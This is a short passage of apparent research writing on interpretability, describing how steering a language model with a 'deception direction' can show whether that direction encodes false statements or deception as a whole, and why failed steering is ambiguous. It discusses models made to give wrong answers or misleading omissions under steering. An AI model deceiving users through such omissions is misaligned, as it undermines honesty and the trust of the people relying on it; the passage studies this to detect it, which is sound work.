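To find out what the direction represents, researchers can add it in situations where one part of the concept can occur without the others. For example, they could steer a model with a deception direction while it does arithmetic for a user who already knows the answer. If the model starts making mistakes, the direction may promote false statements in general. They could also give the model a motive to mislead but allow it to say only true things. A direction for deception as a whole should lead to misleading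 omissions, while one that only promotes false statements should have little effect.

Failure to steer is also ambiguous. Researchers may have added the direction at the wrong layer, token or strength. Or the direction may represent the whole concept but not influence the behaviour they measured, as could be true of the detectors for made-up subjects.
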